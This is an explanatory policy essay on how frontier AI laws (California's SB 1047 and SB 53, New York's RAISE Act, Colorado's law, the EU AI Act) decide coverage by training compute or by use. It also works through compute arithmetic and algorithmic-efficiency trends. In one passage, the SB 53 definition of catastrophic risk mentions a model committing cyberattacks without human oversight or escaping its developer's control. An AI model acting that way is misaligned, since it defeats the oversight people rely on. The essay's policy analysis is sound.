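# Training compute or use: what should trigger the duties in frontier AI law

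## How existing laws decide which developers are covered

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. All three measures aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack with nobody supervising it.

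The models in question are foundation models, which learn from broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. Many companies and researchers train or adapt such models, but most of them work nowhere near the frontier, so a legislature has to decide in advance who owes the duties. It does this with a trigger (or threshold), the test that decides whether a legal duty applies to a model, a company or a use. Some people would base the test on the computing or money that went into training a model. Others would base it on the setting in which AI is used, such as hiring or medicine, and still others on the developer's size or the model's measured abilities.

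### What a trigger can measure

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to report on how the state should approach frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treats a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts those above the value under more scrutiny than those below. American law has many such rules. A business with under $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion in assets gets extra supervision from the Federal Reserve.

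Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities an AI law could use as thresholds into four kinds. Developer-level quantities describe the company, such as its headcount or revenue. Federal workplace-safety rules use headcount to exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Cost-level quantities describe what went into the model, chiefly money and computing. The Clean Air Act similarly requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. Model-level quantities describe what the finished model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, much as a laboratory test decides whether a children's product contains too much lead.

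Impact-level quantities describe a model's reach once it is in use. The European Union's Digital Services Act has such a trigger for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users. Bommasani and colleagues also count the type of use as impact-level, so a rule for AI in hiring, housing or criminal justice has an impact-level trigger too.

Almost all of these quantities, including training compute and revenue, are proxies. They are measurable and stand in for what legislators worry about but cannot measure directly.

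The California Report has three practical tests for how easy a proxy is to work with. One is how early anyone can know the figure. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to budget for it, but they can't get test results until the model exists or user numbers until after release. This timing limits which duties a trigger can be used for. A rule about handling training data, for example, does little good if a company learns only after deployment that the rule applied to it.

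Another test is how easily people can measure the quantity, which depends partly on whether they agree on a method. A third is whether outsiders can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy under which companies judged for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread non-compliance followed. An outside laboratory can rerun an evaluation, but checking training compute may require access to whoever monitors the computers, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe from outside. SB 53 includes nearly the same three criteria in its clause on the state's annual review of the law's definitions. The full text is in AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

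### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. All three state measures set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the same figure. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high.

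Two facts about a training run give a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the training data. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works out how to correct the parameters, which takes about four more. That gives the standard rule of thumb:

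training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (1.4 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 84% of the 10^26 threshold. The developer would need about 16.7 trillion tokens to cross the threshold in this stage of training alone.

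But developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. If this adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26. The model is then over the threshold only if the law counts this second stage, as SB 53 does.

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating attempts rather than learning from them. A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually achieves per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A run on 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second takes about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations.

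### SB 1047

In the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed both chambers, a "covered model" had to be trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million. Bommasani and colleagues describe the bill by the cost test alone. The developer was to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own data centre would use the rental price instead of its own bills.

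A training run can meet the bill's compute condition without meeting its cost condition. A run just over 10^26 on the hardware above takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million, and the bill would have applied. At $1.40, it costs about $97 million, and the bill would not have covered the same model.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The original developer also owed duties over certain "derivatives" of its model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

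The bill required a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to replace all the compute figures through regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The dollar amounts stayed in the statute and rose with inflation.

Before the first training run, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Duties that start before training need a threshold based on something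 the developer knows in advance, and a developer can estimate both compute and its market cost at the planning stage.

The bill also gave someone other than the developer a way to tell when a model might be covered. The operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer that used enough capacity to train a covered model and assess whether the customer intended to train one.

### SB 53

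SB 53 uses a developer's revenue only to distinguish among developers who have already met its compute test. It has no test for the price of computing.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The model in the worked example was therefore not a frontier model at 8.4 × 10^25 operations, but became one after reinforcement learning, at 1.04 × 10^26.

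Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it one. A company can therefore be covered from the first day of a training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include parent and sister companies, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation counts as large. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in 2027. A company that is not a frontier developer has no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue.

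Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In the same round of changes, they gave frontier developers below the threshold lighter transparency reporting requirements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

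Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning another developer's model. Suppose a company downloads another firm's frontier model and trains it a little further. The model's total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, but the company is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the compute the person has used or intends to use.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has these duties:

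- When it releases a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a short transparency report with such things as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
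- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

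Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and keep unreleased models secure. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally.

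The penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the statute sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law without facing a fine under that clause.

### The RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

New York ended up with almost the same test, but it started closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In a memorandum at the time, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

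In the December text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million. The cost included only the final training run, not failed runs or experiments. The definition does not make clear whether the "final training run" included reinforcement learning after the main run.

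A model also qualified as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Act's duties fell on any "large developer", a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

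The $100 million total made a difference only to companies that did nothing but distill, because anybody who had trained a frontier model in the ordinary way had already spent that much on that model alone. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model had made a frontier model under the Act, but it had no duties because its total was $94 million below the threshold.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed all of this and substituted California's definitions nearly word for word. The threshold is 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the upper tier has a revenue test of $500 million. The amendment dropped the distillation route and the spending test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the computing threshold among the amendment's additions,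 but the 10^26 threshold was already in the December text. The amendment did add the revenue test and the lower tier of developers beneath it.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the change. The first has no revenue and has spent $150 million training a model past 10^26 operations. The December text made it a large developer, subject to every duty in the Act, but under the amendment it is a frontier developer in the lower tier. The second earns $5 billion a year and has trained its only model past 10^26 operations, using computing that cost $80 million at market prices. The December text did not cover this company, but the amended Act puts it in the upper tier.

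The original Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act replaces that ban with California's publishing and reporting duties and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

New York still requires more than California in a few respects. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can also write rules to implement the Act.

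The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Companies that only use or host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, as DWT points out. A hospital or a bank, for example, can run a frontier model heavily without coming under the Act.

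| Law | Quantity | Number | Who is caught | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training compute and its market cost | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Developers of covered models | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training; risk assessment before release; no release at unreasonable risk; annual audit |
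| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million in the preceding year | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published framework, summaries of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (since replaced) | Training compute and spending on it | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million per model, or more than $5 million for a distilled model; more than $100 million in total | Large developers | Safety protocol; no deployment at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours |
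| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 (in effect January 1, 2027) | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million in the preceding year | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | As in SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement |

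## The case for triggers based on training compute

Every law in the table begins by counting arithmetic operations, although legislators are worried about a model that could help someone build a weapon. Defenders of the count accept that measuring dangerous abilities would be more direct, but they argue that the measurements can come too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release. By then someone may have misused or stolen it. A duty to protect a model from theft therefore has to start before anyone can test whether the model is worth stealing.

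Developers know their training compute at the planning stage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which Belfield cites, made this argument early. Arnold and Bernardo, two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, took it up in their own names in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on a draft of the California Report. They say companies will usually know whether a threshold covers them because models tend to differ in compute by factors of ten. That holds for most of the field, but less well for a developer close to 10^26, like the one in the worked example that crossed the threshold only through reinforcement learning.

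A compute threshold also exempts almost all developers. Belfield expected frontier rules to cover five to ten companies, each training one or two frontier models a year, or 5 to 20 models a year in total. No university group or start-up could raise the money for such a training run, and for a company that can, compliance is a small part of the total cost.

These arguments depend on a link between training compute and what models can do. Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4, a vastly more capable model, at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Arnold and Bernardo concede exceptions among specialised models but think that bigger is generally better. They add that companies are most likely to deploy the biggest models widely, and that these models are the most likely to have abilities nobody planned. Belfield writes that his proposals would have much less to recommend them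 if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved significantly.

### Compute as a first filter

Arnold and Bernardo call training compute an excellent initial filter and would pair it with evaluations of what the model can do, which track risk more closely but are harder to define and carry out. Compute would be used to identify the few models worth examining, and their developers' duties would depend on the results of the evaluations.

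Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for a filter than catching a harmless one, because nobody does the closer test on the dangerous model, while the harmless model's developer only pays for some testing and paperwork. A legislature that accepts the filter argument should therefore set the threshold fairly low and attach only duties that cost little to meet. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a regulator could lift some requirements from a needlessly caught model after it has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk.

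SB 53 follows this design only in part. Its second test is the developer's revenue, so a frontier developer whose model turns out to have no dangerous abilities still owes the same reports.

Bommasani and colleagues end up close to Arnold and Bernardo, with less enthusiasm. Among measures of what goes into a model, they consider training compute perhaps the most attractive, since spending and dataset size are hard to compare between developers. But they conclude that legislators should not use it alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first screen. They give five weaknesses:

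1. Models for different kinds of material, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of training compute.
2. Algorithms improve so rapidly that the threshold may need very frequent updates.
3. Compute is a limited guide to risk, because it takes no account of how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.
4. Developers are shifting computing from training to inference, the running of a finished model.
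5. Distillation and synthetic data (training material that other models produce) make it complicated to say which operations count.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all who wrote about them accepted that they have significant flaws. The final version in June was more critical of thresholds based only on compute than the draft.

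Defenders of the filter can accept the point about distribution and adoption, since a later test can examine both. Better algorithms, inference and distillation are more serious problems, because each can leave a dangerous model below the threshold, where nobody examines it.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through cleaner training text, better model designs and better settings for the training program. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

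compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the halving time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates about 8 months. Gundlach and colleagues found efficiency gains of about 3 times a year, or 7½ months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gains were 4 times a year, or 6 months.

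If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, Epoch AI's figure, then an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 × 2^(−36/8), or about 4.4 × 10^24, in three years. That is less than half the European Union's threshold and even further below California's. On the hardware in the SB 1047 example, at $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from about $139 million to about $6 million.

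A newer measurement gives a slower rate of improvement in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which means the compute needed for a given score halved roughly every 13 months.

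| Estimate | Halving time | Operations needed after three years for what takes 10^26 now |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | about 13 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 7½ months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Patel and Han used public methods and data, at one ten-millionth of SB 53's compute threshold. Frontier companies have their own private methods and data, so 13 months is probably the slow end of the range. Even at that pace, a threshold fixed at 10^26 is nearly seven times too high after three years if the aim is to keep covering models with the same abilities.

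The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that rate, the largest runs three years from now will be 125 times the size of today's. A developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's will pass any given threshold about 17 months after the leader does. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies every year, and Belfield's estimate of 5 to 20 models a year becomes too low. He expected this, and wrote that governments intended the threshold to rise.

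### What OpenAI's loss figures add

These halving times all describe the past, and there is some evidence that the pace has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts.

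Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. OpenAI had measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The analysis fits the points with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

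This bears on compute thresholds only indirectly. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, the cause must be much faster growth in compute, better methods, or both, and we can't tell which from the loss figures alone. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, the new models are far above 10^26 and any threshold will catch them. If it mostly found better methods, the halving times in the table are already too long.

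The steep stretch may also be OpenAI catching up. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch should flatten out. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises doubts about the measurement because OpenAI's test sample was small and the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He thinks it possible but unlikely that the steep stretch is an artefact.

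Data from one company's models over about nine months are enough to cast doubt on a halving time from before 2026, but not to establish a new one.

### Ability from outside the training count

The same figures show how much a model can improve after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning produced much of the gain.

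These comparisons are an argument against counting pretraining compute alone. They are a weaker argument against SB 53, which also counts compute used for reinforcement learning. A developer that shifts its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning still has to count the operations used in both.

Inference happens after training, so the computing it uses isn't included in training compute. A model can use more computing at this stage by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can check the answers. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This uses 50 times as much computing as one attempt, but the model's training compute hasn't changed. This matters in practice because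 progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and reasoning models drove the change.

In 2024, before most of the reasoning models existed, Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted because they ignore what developers can do at inference and assume a stable link between compute and ability. Pistillo and Villalobos later listed four ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one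 pass might need only 10^24 in one that relies heavily on inference. He still considers training compute a useful pre-screen.

Arnold and Bernardo reasonably point out that when two models get the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better, so training compute still ranks models roughly in the right order. But a legal threshold also has to mark the amount of training compute at which a model becomes worth worrying about, and that amount falls as users apply more inference compute.

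Distillation leaves a wider gap, because the new model (the student) benefits from a stronger model's training without repeating it. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^24 operations training a student on the answers of a rival's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. SB 53's definition appears to count only the student's operations, because the company has trained a new model rather than modified the rival's. New York's original text covered distilled models separately, but the amendment removed that provision.

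Arnold and Bernardo would decide which models a rule covers by the type of duty it imposes. Covering one of several similar models may be enough for a rule that mainly produces paperwork, but a rule meant to prevent a particular misuse may stop working unless it also covers distilled copies.

### Who checks the count

For now, regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States under President Biden's order and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

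Cloud companies could already help auditors check some training compute figures. Their billing records show the type of chip and the chip-hours each customer used, which is most of what an auditor needs for the hardware formula. But one company's records don't cover a run split between several providers, or a run in the developer's own data centre. Software that detects AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training runs. Tamper-proof counters on the chips themselves would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use.

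Hiding a whole frontier run would be hard because of the staff, chips and electricity it takes. A developer at 1.04 × 10^26 operations could more easily get its count down to 9.9 × 10^25, since that would take only a favourable reading of which experiments belong to the run.

### Updating the threshold

The usual response to concerns that a compute threshold will become obsolete is to update it. Arnold and Bernardo consider updating perhaps the most important part of any AI law, and they expect a law without it to stop covering the right models by default. They want reviews at fixed intervals, a capable body to do them, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that the body can't expand its reach. They also wrote that SB 1047's final draft had no updating apart from inflation. That is wrong for the version that passed, under which a state agency would reset the compute figures by regulation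 every year.

SB 53 has a weaker process for updating its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Legislature can ignore the recommendations. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. It must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, along with three criteria that resemble the California Report's: timing, simplicity and outside verification.

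Training compute does well on timing and fairly well on simplicity. The list doesn't include how closely a measure follows risk, although Arnold and Bernardo had urged adding this to the California Report's own criteria.

The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. In August, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's online register of agency reports showed no recommendations filed.

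Annual reviews are slow compared with the changes they are supposed to track. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 between one review and the next, even before the Legislature debates a response.

It is harder to decide which way to move the threshold. To keep covering models with the abilities that a 10^26 model has today, the state would have to lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, and the law would then cover anyone with a few million dollars to spend. To keep covering only the largest models, the state would have to raise the threshold about a hundredfold. The wording of SB 53 favors raising it, since the law directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

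Raising the threshold makes sense if abilities become less worrying as people get used to them. Arnold and Bernardo expect regulators to come to understand some models well enough to exempt them from the duties. Raising it makes much less sense for expert help with a biological weapon, which is no safer coming from a model that costs $6 million to train than from one that costs $139 million. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by amounts of death and damage that don't rise as frontier models advance.

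Updating can therefore keep a compute threshold useful for identifying the leading companies, provided that the Legislature acts on the advice. As training comes to need less compute, updating helps only temporarily, because each cut in the threshold brings in more developers who pose little risk. It helps even less with inference and distillation. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations falls below a threshold of 10^26 and would fall below even one of 4.4 × 10^24.

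## The case for triggers based on use

Newsom (2024) objected to the compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047 when he vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

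These complaints call for different laws. If a small model trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen, legislators would need a lower compute threshold or a test of what models can do to cover it. A rule about AI in hiring would miss it. Only the complaint about basic functions supports a use-based trigger, which attaches duties to the setting where people deploy AI. Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, who reported on the veto, gave examples that fit this complaint: small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones do customer service.

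Mowshowitz, who quoted their article when he responded to the veto in his newsletter, disagreed with both complaints. He did not believe Newsom would have signed a broader bill, because Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that this one could have a chilling effect. On the complaint about basic functions, he pointed out that the bill dealt with whether a model was safe to release and didn't restrict its functions.

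He is mostly right about that. A shop that ran its customer service on a covered model would have had no duties under SB 1047. But Newsom's complaint is still partly right, because the model's developer would have faced the same testing and audit requirements whether it sold the model for customer service or for running power stations.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and Fortune (2024) reported that he called for a future bill focused only on AI in high-risk environments.

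### Why advocates prefer rules about use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued at length for triggers based on use. Its essay *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault 2025) argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write a separate code for making hammers. In the 1990s, legislators likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people and companies responsible for how they used them.

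These examples assume that harm depends on context. A model that summarises a CV does little harm when the applicant wants help with the wording, but the same summary can keep someone out of a job when an employer uses it to reject people. Some opponents of SB 1047 express this in the slogan that safety is not a model property.

A related argument is that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made it in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…* (2024), an op-ed against SB 1047. She objected to holding a model's provider responsible when somebody else misuses it. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the bill didn't require developers to predict every use, only to have reasonable safeguards against a short list of critical harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks.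 His reply is a good one for those harms, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents without knowing who will ask. But it doesn't extend to discrimination in hiring, which a developer can hardly test for without knowing the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores.

Li also expected the bill to hurt open models, whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download and change. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models the developer controls, and to the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The amendments dealt with the shutdown problem but left in place the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban is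 harder to satisfy with open weights because the developer can't withdraw or repair them after release.

The economic argument is that regulating development puts start-ups at a disadvantage. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from a16z, calls this kind of regulation "a bank shot" because it addresses harm indirectly. To stop fraud, a state can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require an assessment from everyone who builds a tool that might help them. Big companies can absorb the cost of such paperwork more easily than small ones can. The firm invests in start-ups, and Li had founded one, World Labs, so both had an interest in the outcome.

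The argument has force against development rules in general, but much less against a rule that starts at 10^26 operations, since hardly any start-up trains a model that large. Mowshowitz looked for signs that investors feared SB 1047. He found no substantial movement in the share prices of the large AI companies on September 17, 2024, when the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, or on the first trading day after the veto. This suggests that investors expected the bill to have little effect on those companies, but share prices don't measure how it would have affected university laboratories or unlisted start-ups, which were Li's concern.

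None of these advocates opposed all regulation. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, told Fortune in July 2024 that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Perault wants states to enforce their existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and to train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

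Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind, SB 205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence consequential decisions about people. According to the state's official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A deployer was presumed to have done so if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and let people appeal to a human where feasible.

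SB 205 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI later sued to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

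The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out the new trigger in three parts. The software must process personal data to produce an output such as a score or ranking. Someone must use that output in a decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. And the output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

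The law excludes chatbots that give information or generate content if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A developer can therefore keep a general-purpose chatbot outside the law largely through its marketing and terms of use.

Duties under SB 26-189 begin on January 1, 2027, but it is uncertain when the state will enforce them. The court order in xAI's case also applies to this replacement law, and it bars enforcement for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the draft rules, the attorney general has also said that his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"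 while businesses adapt (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra two-fifths of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers lenders, landlords and employers across a state, and much less than Perault's plan to rely on enforcement would need.

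A use-based trigger can also be harder on small organisations than a compute threshold. Colorado's law has no size exemption and also covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's regulations on automated decisions, which take effect the same day as Colorado's law, are narrower. They apply only to businesses with more than about $28 million in revenue or with large data operations, and only when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. California will then have a use-based trigger for automated decisions alongside SB 53's compute threshold for frontier developers.

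### The European Union uses both

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the list covers only particular uses within these areas, so not every system in them counts as high-risk. Both the companies that provide high-risk systems and those that deploy them have duties.

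Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

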